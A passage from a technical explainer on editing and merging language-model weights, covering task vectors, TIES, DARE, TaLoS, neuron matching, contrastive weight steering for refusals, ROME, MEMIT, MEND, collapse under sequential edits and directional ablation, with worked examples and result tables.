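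|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | learn both | 1.4 | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| Unrelated | lose task 2 | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | learn both | 0.2 | 95.6% | 92.5% |
| Aligned | lose task 2 | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | learn both | 0.6 | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Contradictory | lose task 2 | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

Consistent with the theory, aligned tasks are easy to combine and hard to separate, while contradictory tasks are hard to combine and easy to separate. The removal in the last row is probably the least successful, although it looks like the most successful. With two possible answers, a model that is right 5% of the time has not forgotten the task, because reversing its answers would make them right 95% of the time.

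Combining task vectors can also help with a new task. In another test on coloured digits, the best mixture of two vectors scored 91.7% on a third task, compared with 88.1% for the better of the two fine-tuned models and 92.2% for a model fine-tuned on the third task itself. Li and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a suitable mixture exists as long as at least one of the original tasks correlates with the new one.

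### Reducing interference

Developers who download fine-tuned models from different sources can't control how the task vectors conflict, but they can modify the vectors before adding them. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) identifies two problems. First, many entries of a task vector hardly matter, but averaging them with important entries from other models dilutes the important ones. Second, entries with opposite signs cancel, as in the two-weight example.

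TIES keeps the largest entries of each task vector, typically the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. For each weight it then adds up the remaining changes, takes the sign of the total and averages only the changes with that sign. If task A's change of −0.3 and task B's change of 0.5 both remain, TIES discards task A's change and uses 0.5, while a plain average would be 0.1.

With λ tuned on held-out data, TIES scored 76.9% on T5-Large, compared with 73.3% for plain addition. On the CLIP model ViT-L/14, it scored 86.0%, compared with 84.5%. Separate fine-tuned models scored 88.8% and 94.2%, respectively, so most of the loss from merging remained. With fixed settings, TIES beat plain addition in three of four cases but did worse on T5-Base (69.7% against 73.2%).

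The result of TIES can depend on the order of the models unless it merges them all at once. Suppose three models change a weight by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.25. Merging the first two gives 0.2, and adding the third gives −0.25. Merging the first and third gives 0.3, and adding the second gives 0.2. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025), which tests combinations of merging methods on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, merges models one after another, so the order may have affected some of its results.

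*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes DARE, which deletes a random share p of a task vector's entries and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, one entry in ten is kept and multiplied by ten, so the average effect on each neuron is unchanged. In a neuron with 4,096 inputs that contribute equally to the change, the typical error is about 5% of the total change, or about 16% if p is 0.99. Errors average out better over more inputs, which may help explain why larger models tolerated more deletion, up to 99% at 70 billion parameters.

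DARE works only when the weight changes are small. Fine-tuning usually moved weights by less than 0.002, but further pretraining moved some by about 0.03, and DARE then failed. When Yu and colleagues used DARE to merge a coding model with an instruction-following model, the coding model's score on the MBPP programming test rose by 19.57%. Simple averaging also gave satisfactory results, so deleting entries may not account for much of that gain.

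Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, try to prevent interference during fine-tuning. In the linear approximation, a task vector τ leaves another task's outputs unchanged if τ · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for that task's inputs x. Checking this directly would require data from every task. Their method, TaLoS, instead finds the weights to which the model's predictions are least sensitive and trains only those, freezing the other 90% to 99%. When they used data from one task to find the least sensitive 10% of weights and deleted them, the model largely kept its accuracy on other tasks as well, which suggests that much the same weights are unimportant across tasks.

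The team compared the methods on CLIP and T5. For addition, the table gives average accuracy over all the tasks. For negation, it gives accuracy on the task to be removed (lower is better), while preserving at least 95% of the accuracy on a control task.

| Method | Addition, ViT-B/32 | Addition, T5-Large | Negation, ViT-L/14 | Negation, T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 47.7% | 51.7% | 65.5% | 51.7% |
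| Plain task vectors | 71.3% | 75.4% | 20.6% | 41.5% |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.7% | 69.4% | 10.9% | 41.4% |
| TIES | 74.8% | 74.3% | 24.5% | 46.2% |
| DARE | 70.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 41.3% |
| TaLoS | 79.7% | 79.1% | 10.7% | 37.2% |

TaLoS did best throughout, and on ViT-B/32 each training step took less than half as long as in ordinary fine-tuning. Linearised fine-tuning took nearly twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning and did worse on T5 addition. DARE made almost no difference, and TIES, which is designed for addition, made negation worse. None of the methods removed language tasks well. Unlike TIES and DARE, TaLoS has to be applied during fine-tuning, so it can't repair task vectors from models that others have already trained.

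### Matching neurons before merging

The methods above combine models that started from the same weights. Models trained from different random weights have their neurons in unrelated orders, so averaging their weights mixes neurons that do different things.

The two-neuron network shows the problem even when both models compute the same function. Averaging its weights, (1, 0, 3, 2, 1, −1), with those of its swapped version, (2, 1, −1, 1, 0, 3), gives (1.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 0.5, 1), the weights of the network y = 2 relu(1.5x + 0.5). At x = 1 its output is 4, while both original networks output 0.

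*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reorders one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging. Its fastest method looks for the order that maximises the dot product of the two lists of weights, which is the sum of the products of entries in the same position. In the example, the dot product is −2 before the neurons are swapped back and 16 after, so the method finds the right match.

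With one hidden layer, standard algorithms quickly find the best order for the neurons. With more layers, the best order for each layer depends on the order of its neighbours, and Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. Their method improves the order one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes. One alternative matches neurons that respond similarly to the same data, and another uses gradient descent to search for an order that makes the merged network work well. The gradient method gave the best results but took far more computation.

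The paper measures success by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss along the straight line between two networks minus the two networks' average loss. After matching, the barrier was zero for networks that classify handwritten digits and for very wide networks that classify small photographs. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. Networks of ordinary width still had barriers, and the paper constructs a case where no reordering of neurons removes the barrier. Arbitrary neuron order is therefore one reason separately trained networks don't merge, but probably not the only one.

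Merging more than two networks is harder. Ainsworth and colleagues match each network in turn to the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a bad network, because the others may not yet match each other. The paper instead merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, which takes more computation.

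Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually need no matching. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that pretraining gives each neuron a role and fine-tuning mostly preserves it. They also give a bound for two trained models:

loss of the average − average of the losses ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Halving the distance makes the bound four times smaller. Training from random weights moves a model much further than fine-tuning does, which may be why Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues could not add task vectors from a random start, even though their networks shared it.

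### Contrastive weight steering

A task vector includes everything that fine-tuning changed, not just the intended behaviour. A vector from toxic online comments, for example, may also contain the style of online comments in general. Fierro and Roger proposed contrastive weight steering in 2025 to isolate the behaviour. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show it and another to show its opposite, then add the difference to the original:

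θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

If one copy's weights change by (0.5, 0.3) and the other's by (0.5, −0.2), subtracting the second change from the first cancels the part they share and leaves (0, 0.5).

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, tested a version of this method that changes only the MLP output matrices. The goal was to make models refuse harmful requests in five categories, such as crime and health, without refusing harmless requests on the same topics. They trained one copy to begin its answers to harmful requests with a refusal and the other to begin by agreeing. They compared the result with a steering vector, with a steering vector that switches on only when a classifier flags the prompt, and with their own method. These are the refusal rates for crime:

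| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Gemma 3 4B, harmful | Gemma 3 4B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 42.2% | 1.2% | 34.8% | 0.4% |
| Steering vector | 84.6% | 25.0% | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| Steering vector on flagged prompts | 81.8% | 1.8% | 78.4% | 19.4% |
| Contrastive weight steering | 86.0% | 15.4% | 83.0% | 3.0% |
| C-ΔΘ | 83.6% | 2.6% | 90.8% | 2.8% |

On all six models in the study, contrastive weight steering caused fewer refusals of harmless crime-related prompts than an unconditional steering vector did. It caused more refusals of harmful prompts on the three Llama models and fewer on the three Gemma models. A steering vector applied only to flagged prompts did better than weight steering on Llama 3.1 8B but much worse on Gemma 3 4B. Kasliwal and colleagues were promoting their own method and ran each test only once, so small differences are weak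 evidence.

C-ΔΘ makes the same kind of edit but trains only the neurons that seem most important for refusal, changing less than 5% of the model's weights. To find them, it compares runs in which the same harmful prompt is followed by a refusal or by agreement, and estimates how much each MLP neuron contributes to the difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, editing the least important neurons instead gave refusal rates on harmful prompts that were about 20 points lower on average. But this edit still raised the refusal rate on harmful crime-related prompts from 42.2% to 65.0%, so refusal doesn't depend only on the neurons C-ΔΘ selects.

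The edits also affected requests outside their categories. On SORRY-Bench, a separate set of unsafe requests, the crime edit raised Llama's refusals of health requests from 50% to 90%. The extra refusals may be welcome, since these requests are unsafe. Broad knowledge scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original, but the score for following instructions fell by up to 8.5 points.

Kasliwal and colleagues also combined their edits for sexual content and health in Gemma 3 4B. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from about 6% for either edit alone to 1.6%, which they interpret as better selectivity. But refusals of harmful health prompts also fell, from 53.0% to 39.6%, so the combined edit may simply have been weaker.

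Weight changes and steering vectors can also complement each other. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that fine-tuning an MLP block changes only what the block adds to the residual stream, while steering applied after the block acts on the whole stream. Training both together worked better than training either alone.

Storing a steering change in the weights avoids extra computation each time the model runs, but later fine-tuning can remove its effect. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that behaviour sometimes largely returned to what it was before the edit, even though fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the weight change on average and never more than 2%. Checking that an edit is still present in the weights therefore does not show that it still works.

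## Rewriting stored facts with a computed update

Making a task vector requires a fine-tuning run. But to change a single fact, such as the city where a landmark is, one can compute the new weights directly with a formula. The best-known formulas treat one matrix of an MLP block as a memory from which the model retrieves facts.

### An MLP matrix as a memory

The second matrix of an MLP block takes the activations of the hidden neurons and returns a vector for the residual stream. Call the matrix W, its input the key k and its output the value v, so that v = Wk. (These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention.) If k₁ and k₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, the matrix

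W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

returns exactly v₁ for k₁ and v₂ for k₂. If there are more keys than dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular, and the matrix can usually return only approximately the right values.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built an editor on this view, which dates from the 1970s. They assume that training found the W with the smallest total squared error over all stored pairs. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the columns of V, this W satisfies

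WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

C is the sum of kkᵀ over all stored keys, and it records which directions the keys tend to point in.

Suppose we want the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle. The editor, ROME (rank-one model editing), needs a key k* for the Space Needle and a value v* that leads to "Paris". To get the key, it runs the model on 50 random openings followed by "Space Needle" and averages the activations at the last token of the name. To get the value, it uses gradient descent to find a replacement for the block's output at that token that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Neither step changes the model's weights. Meng and colleagues chose the layer and the token from experiments on how the model recalls facts, though whether locating a fact helps to edit it is a separate question.

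### ROME's rank-one update

The new matrix Ŵ has to satisfy Ŵk* = v* exactly and otherwise keep the error on the old pairs as small as possible. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, gives the condition

ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

where Λ is an unknown column vector. Subtracting WC = VKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, so

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Multiplying by k* and requiring the result to equal v* gives

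Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The change, Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, is a rank-one update. The old values V no longer appear in the formula, so the editor needs only C, which it estimates from the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text.

### Where side effects come from

Suppose W has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and C is the identity matrix. The key (1, 0) gives (2, 1), and the edit should change this to (5, 1). The required change is (3, 0), so ROME adds the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0). The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 3) because it is perpendicular to the edited key. But the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) changes from (1.2, 3) to (3, 3). This change of (1.8, 0) is 0.6 times the intended one, because the key's dot product with (1, 0) is 0.6. In the same way, the edit changes the output for any other stored fact in proportion to the dot product of its key with the edited key.

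C can shift this side effect to a direction that is rare in the sample. Suppose the stored keys often point along q = (0.6, 0.8), so that C = I + 9qqᵀ. ROME then multiplies the required change by the row (1, −0.64) instead of (1, 0). The output at q moves by only 0.09 of the change instead of 0.6, but the output at (0, 1), which did not move before, moves by −0.64 of it.

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between real keys in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. The cosine similarity was about 0.04 between keys for different subjects and 0.88 to 0.92 between keys for differently worded prompts about the same fact. An edit with C set to the identity should therefore carry over well to new wordings and barely affect other subjects. In tests on several facts about one subject, replacing C with the identity reduced the shift caused by rewording from 26.1 to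 17.4. The edited answer could withstand a shift of about 23.3 on average, which lies between those two values, so weighting by C may sometimes harm generalisation.

The first tests of ROME used CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues compiled for the purpose. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one, which is easier than getting the model to say it. Locality is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer stays more probable. These are the results for single edits to GPT-2 XL, in percent:

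| Method | Success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text describing him as the inventor of a vaccine, but it still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy. The edits work in only one direction, however. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its answer to a question about Seattle's best-known landmark.

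### MEMIT and many facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts. Their editor, MEMIT, drops the requirement that the new value be exact and minimises the squared error over the old and new pairs together. For the new pairs (kᵢ, vᵢ), the same condition as before becomes

(W + Δ)(C + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ) = VKᵀ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

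Subtracting WC = VKᵀ and writing rᵢ = vᵢ − Wkᵢ for the change that each fact needs gives

Δ = (Σ rᵢkᵢᵀ)(C + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The update depends on the facts only through two sums, so the order of the facts in a batch doesn't matter. In the terms of Deep Sets, the encoder turns each fact into two matrices, and the decoder inverts one sum and multiplies the result by the other. C is now the average of kkᵀ in the text sample multiplied by a number, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old facts count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, where ROME requires the new facts to be stored exactly and MEMIT minimizes a squared error.

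MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters). It first computes what the residual stream should contain after the last of these layers. The first layer then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current and target contents, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on, with new measurements after every step.

The next table gives results after 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. Fluency is a score that falls when the model's text becomes repetitive.

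| Method | Success | Generalisation | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 |
| MEMIT, one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |

ROME's scores of about 50% suggest that the model could no longer distinguish new answers from true ones. ROME had worked well for 10 edits and began to deteriorate at 32. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours for the batch, or 2.7 seconds per fact.

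### Batches and sequences

Batch editing requires all the facts in advance, but in practice new ones keep arriving. Suppose a memory with a single output starts with the weights (0, 0) and should give 1 for both (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If ROME, with C set to the identity, edits (1, 0) first, the weights become (1, 0) and then (1.24, 0.32). The memory now gives exactly 1 for the second input but 1.24 for the first. Reversing the order of the edits swaps these outputs. Starting from (0, 0), MEMIT, with C set to 0.1 times the identity, edits both facts in one batch and gives 0.94 for each.

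MEMIT can reach the same result one fact at a time if it adds kkᵀ to C after every edit, so that the new fact counts as an old one in later edits. This equivalence holds for a single matrix with fixed keys and values. In a full model, every edit also changes the inputs of later layers, so the keys and target values for the next fact depend on the earlier edits.

Small overlaps also add up. If every edit moves an unrelated output by 4% of the edit's size in a random direction, the total shift after 1,000 edits is about 0.04 × √1000, or 1.3 times the size of a full edit. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit 2,000 facts in GPT-J one at a time, and locality fell continuously. The model still forgot only about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

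*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects old facts with a stricter rule. It multiplies the update by a matrix P that removes every direction in which the protected keys point. In the earlier example, protecting q = (0.6, 0.8) means using P = I − qqᵀ, which turns the key (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48). Scaling this so that the edit still takes full effect gives the row (1, −0.75). The output at q stays exactly the same, while the output at (0, 1) moves by −0.75 times the intended change. If the edited key points along q, no edit is possible. Real keys vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so the method treats directions with very little variation as free to edit, and the protection is only approximate.

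### Editors that learn from gradients

MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a small network to produce edits. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is gkᵀ, where k is the key and g is the gradient with respect to the block's output. So an ordinary gradient step is also a rank-one update and has the same overlap problem as ROME. In Llama 3 8B, the full gradient for W has about 59 million entries, but g and k together have only 18,432. MEND takes these two vectors as input and returns improved versions, whose product is the edit. It learns this from many example edits, with a loss that rewards success and penalises changes elsewhere.

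In the CounterFact test on GPT-2 XL, MEND had a success rate of 99.1% but a locality of only 37.9%. Its performance also declined after about six edits to GPT-J.

MALMEN, by Tan and colleagues (2024), addresses this by combining the edits in a batch through least squares. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the general form of the calculation for editors of this type:

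Δ = (Σ uᵢkᵢᵀ)(Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where uᵢ is the output change proposed for fact i. This is MEMIT's formula with λI in place of C, so order within a batch again makes no difference. Long sequences of batches are another matter. After 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, MALMEN's success was 95% on FEVER, a collection of true and false claims, but 4% on ZsRE. MEND scored 36% and 0%.

### What a successful edit changes

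Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, asked whether an edited model has learned the new fact or only a link between a name and a word. They tested nine editors of the ROME and MEMIT type on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 2,000 edits from each of four collections. One edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. After making the edits, they had the model complete negated prompts such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also made edits with "is not English" and tested them with "is". The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama 3 8B named the new answer after MEMIT edits.

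| Requests | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

The last two columns should be close to zero. The other editors behaved similarly. The result arises largely because the key comes from the last token of "Darrieux", and the causal mask prevents that token from drawing on later words. The key is therefore the same whether "is" or "is not" follows, and the editor only searches for a value that makes "English" likely.

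The low figure for Wiki-CounterFact shows that the failure is not universal, although Liu and colleagues describe the failure as a complete collapse on all four collections. Their main tables have no results for unedited models, which may sometimes ignore "not" too. A model that completes the negated sentence with "French" before the edit and "English" after it has arguably learned the new fact as well as it knew the old one.

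Their other test is harder to dismiss. They asked the edited model whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5 7B, the model produced the new answer 93.4% of the time on CounterFact, but its true-or-false accuracy was 37.3%. On ZsRE, the figures were 96.5% and 48.8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so on CounterFact the model mostly rejected statements that it would complete the same way itself.

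Scoring can also make edits look better than they are. Besides supplying the correct earlier tokens, as in the KLOD tests, many evaluations cut the answer off at the right length, which no real user does. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found that some editing methods did far worse when the model had to write the answer freely.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, used free answers throughout and had a larger model judge them. After sequential ZsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit, the most stable of the weight editors they tested, scored 69.5% on success, 55.5% on generalisation and 8.6% on portability, which is success on related questions. They also tested SCR, which leaves the weights unchanged, stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt.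 The table compares AlphaEdit and SCR on a version of the same Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason step by step.

| Method, after sequential edits | Success | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The unedited model scores only 15.5 on locality, so this measure apparently counts correct answers rather than unchanged ones. SCR beat every weight editor in all of the team's comparisons of editing performance, but it answered more slowly. Weight edits can also fail in reasoning models, because even when an edit produces the right next token, the model can then recall the old fact during its reasoning and return to it.

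### Collapse after many edits

Ren and colleagues propose that small edits can do widespread damage because a model's internal vectors vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit moves the vectors by c in a direction where their typical size is s, the relative change is c/s. A change of 0.01 is negligible where the typical size is 10, but it is ten times the normal signal where the typical size is 0.001. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction was about 4 million times as strong as the weakest. In the worst case, the errors from successive edits point the same way, and the relative change grows in proportion to the number of edits.

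The mathematics is sound, but a large relative change matters only if later layers use that direction, and the theory does not establish that they do. Ren and colleagues call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis. In their data, larger relative changes were associated with lower success for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but AlphaEdit showed no significant relationship.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability*, shows how easily a standard evaluation can miss a collapse. Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits with several editors and then gave the models MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Three of five pairings of model and method fell to roughly that level:

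- AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 7B scored 27.5%, down from 62.75%.
- MEMIT on Mistral 7B scored 24.25%.
- A LoRA editor with aggressive settings scored 21.25% on Mistral 7B.

Edit success stayed at 1.00 in all these runs, and locality looked normal. MEMIT on Qwen2.5 7B kept a score of 60.5%, so the outcome depends on the combination of method and model and is hard to predict. Anand used the published settings except that the text sample for estimating C was a fifth of the usual size, which may have somewhat worsened the results of MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

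Other results for AlphaEdit vary just as much. Ren and colleagues found that the reasoning model's accuracy in mathematics hardly changed after 100 AlphaEdit edits, whereas ROME reduced it almost to zero. Ma and colleagues found that after 20,000 edits, AlphaEdit still had a success rate of 86% on ZsRE with Llama 3 8B, but 0% with Mistral 7B.

### Damage to the weighing of evidence

Anand's main experiment concerns models that keep their general ability. Many deployed systems retrieve documents and have to decide whether to trust a document or the model's own memory when the two conflict. For 174 facts that no edit had touched, Anand gave Qwen2.5 7B a passage and measured

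M = log P(the passage's answer) − log P(the remembered answer)

where the passage contradicts the model's memory. A large positive M means that the model trusts the passage, and a large negative one means that it trusts its memory. A useful model has widely spread values, because it trusts some passages and firmly rejects others. It should also be right more often when M is far from zero, since a system can then decline to answer the uncertain cases. Anand summarises this with the average error rate as the system goes from answering only its most confident cases to answering all of them.

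| Version after 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of M, relative to before | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.75% | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random change of matching size | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| LoRA with gentle settings | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.62 | 0.102 |

The gently edited LoRA model had the same MMLU score as before but was much worse at judging which passages to trust. It tended to keep its own answers more often, while the MEMIT model accepted the passages more often, so neither problem is simply a shift towards or away from documents. Larger random changes that cut the MMLU score to 37.25% raised the average error by only 0.088. General damage therefore doesn't seem to explain the effect, although the LoRA model's perplexity tripled.

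In a test with actual retrieval, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after the MEMIT edits and to 47.1% after the gentle LoRA edits. The test was deliberately hard, since every question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. Still, the edits may make retrieval less reliable for a developer who plans to edit some facts and retrieve others.

MEMIT changed five layers, and Anand added each layer's saved change to the original model separately. No single layer's change noticeably affected the spread, so checking the layers one at a time would have missed the problem. Removing any one of the five from the full edit undid only about half of the narrowing.

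The order of the edits mattered in some cases. On Mistral 7B, gentle LoRA edits raised the average error by 0.047, 0.090 or 0.149, depending only on the order of the same 1,000 facts. On Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT took the facts in batches of 100 and raised the average error by 0.102 and 0.107 for two orders.

### Methods for very long sequences

Researchers have responded to the collapse problem with editors that stay stable for far more than 1,000 edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, start from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

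W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the strength of each part. In Llama 3 8B, the strongest parts, with 5% of the total strength, alone recovered about 63% of the model's performance on GLUE, a set of short language tasks. Adding noise along the strong directions did severe damage, while the same amount along the weak ones did very little. During 2,000 MEMIT edits, the strong directions gradually rotated away from their original positions as the model's abilities collapsed.

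REVIVE removes the part of every update that involves a strong direction. If W is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and the first direction is protected, REVIVE sets the first row and first column of the update to zero and keeps only the bottom-right entry. It can be added to existing editors. After 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, it raised MEMIT's success rate from 0.08% to 83.45%. Across the editors, models with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their GLUE performance, whereas GLUE performance with MEMIT alone had fallen to nearly zero by 3,000 edits.

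These findings are in tension with Ren and colleagues' theory that the weak directions are the fragile ones. One team measured the model's internal vectors and the other its weight matrices. But Zhang and colleagues' explanation has stronger support at present, because they tested it by adding noise and by building a method that works.

Ma and colleagues normalise the gradients instead. Their editor, StableEdit, keeps a running record of the gradients g from all edits. It subtracts their mean from each new gradient, rescales the result so that no direction dominates, and then applies the least-squares formula. Subtracting the mean removes the component that edits share, which would otherwise build up. The record becomes more accurate over time, so early edits can make later ones work better. StableEdit therefore begins with some warm-up edits.

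The team ran it for up to 2 million edits, at about 0.1 seconds each, compared with 6 seconds for AlphaEdit. After 500,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, success was 72.4% and generalisation 66.9%. GLUE scores stayed close to their original level in tests of up to 30,000 edits. In a test on Mistral 7B without normalisation, scores were almost identical to those of the unedited model (39.13% success against 39.14%), apparently because the updates had become too small to have any effect. Ma and colleagues describe this as a collapse in performance, but the test doesn't show that the updates damaged the model.

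REVIVE and StableEdit show that repeated editing need not destroy a model, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters and abilities as simple as those in GLUE. The evidence that side effects are small is weaker. After 10,000 edits on CounterFact, MEMIT's locality score was 62.2% with REVIVE and 48.1% without it, both far below the original 89.7%. StableEdit's locality score rose from 38.9% to 53.8% in the run of 500,000 edits, so that score can't be measuring whether unrelated answers stayed the same.

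Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use the newer tests from Liu and colleagues. Good GLUE scores can't replace those tests or Anand's. In Anand's tests, a model had become much worse at weighing evidence although its MMLU score was unchanged.

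## Removing one direction from a layer's output

ROME and MEMIT change what an MLP block returns for particular subjects, such as the Space Needle. Some behaviours, such as refusing requests or repeating the same lines, occur with all kinds of subjects, so there is no single key to edit. But if the residual stream shifts in roughly the same direction whenever one of these behaviours occurs, a developer can estimate that direction and change how much of it a layer adds.

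### Estimating the direction

This approach assumes the stream is roughly a sum of features, each with its own direction and a strength that varies by token. *Steering large language models* (Wendler, 2024) gives the example of a multilingual model whose stream has one part for a concept and another for the language the model will express it in.

The direction for a behaviour is found by running the model on texts with and without the behaviour, averaging the stream over each group, and subtracting one average from the other. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share. Dividing the difference by its length gives a vector u of length 1.

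Suppose the stream has only two dimensions and averages (5, 6) on repetitive texts and (2, 2) on other texts. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). If the repetitive texts were all about algebra and the others about history, u would also reflect the difference between those subjects. Using pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour avoids this problem.

### Removing or flipping the component

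Leaving out any bias, an MLP block's output has one term per hidden neuron:

Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …

where hⱼ is neuron j's activation and wⱼ is its column of the output matrix W. The dot product u · wⱼ measures how far neuron j pushes the stream along u when it is active. The edit replaces a column w with

w′ = w − α(u · w)u

Because u · u = 1, the new component along u is

u · w′ = (1 − α)(u · w)

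With α = 1 the component disappears, and with α = 2 it changes sign. With α = 6, a component of +1 becomes −5. The part of the column perpendicular to u stays the same.

Let u = (0.6, 0.8), and let W have the columns w₁ = (3, −1) and w₂ = (4, −3). Their components along u are 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 and 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. With α = 6, the first column becomes (3, −1) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.6, −5.8), whose component along u is −5. The second column does not change because its component along u is 0.

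Since the change to each column is some multiple of u, the edit to the matrix is a rank-one update:

W′ = W + uvᵀ, where vⱼ = −α(u · wⱼ)

To leave a column unchanged, an editor sets its entry in v to zero. In the example, v = (−6, 0). For each token, the edit adds (v · h)u to the block's output. ROME's update is also rank-one, but its row vector responds mainly to one subject's key, while v responds to any neuron whose column has a component along u.

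### The edit that stopped Qwen's loops

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model, has a thinking mode for reasoning at length before answering, but in this mode it often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Its developers warn about this problem. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as editors of other models. In one experiment, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics by editing the Qwen model's weights without gradients.

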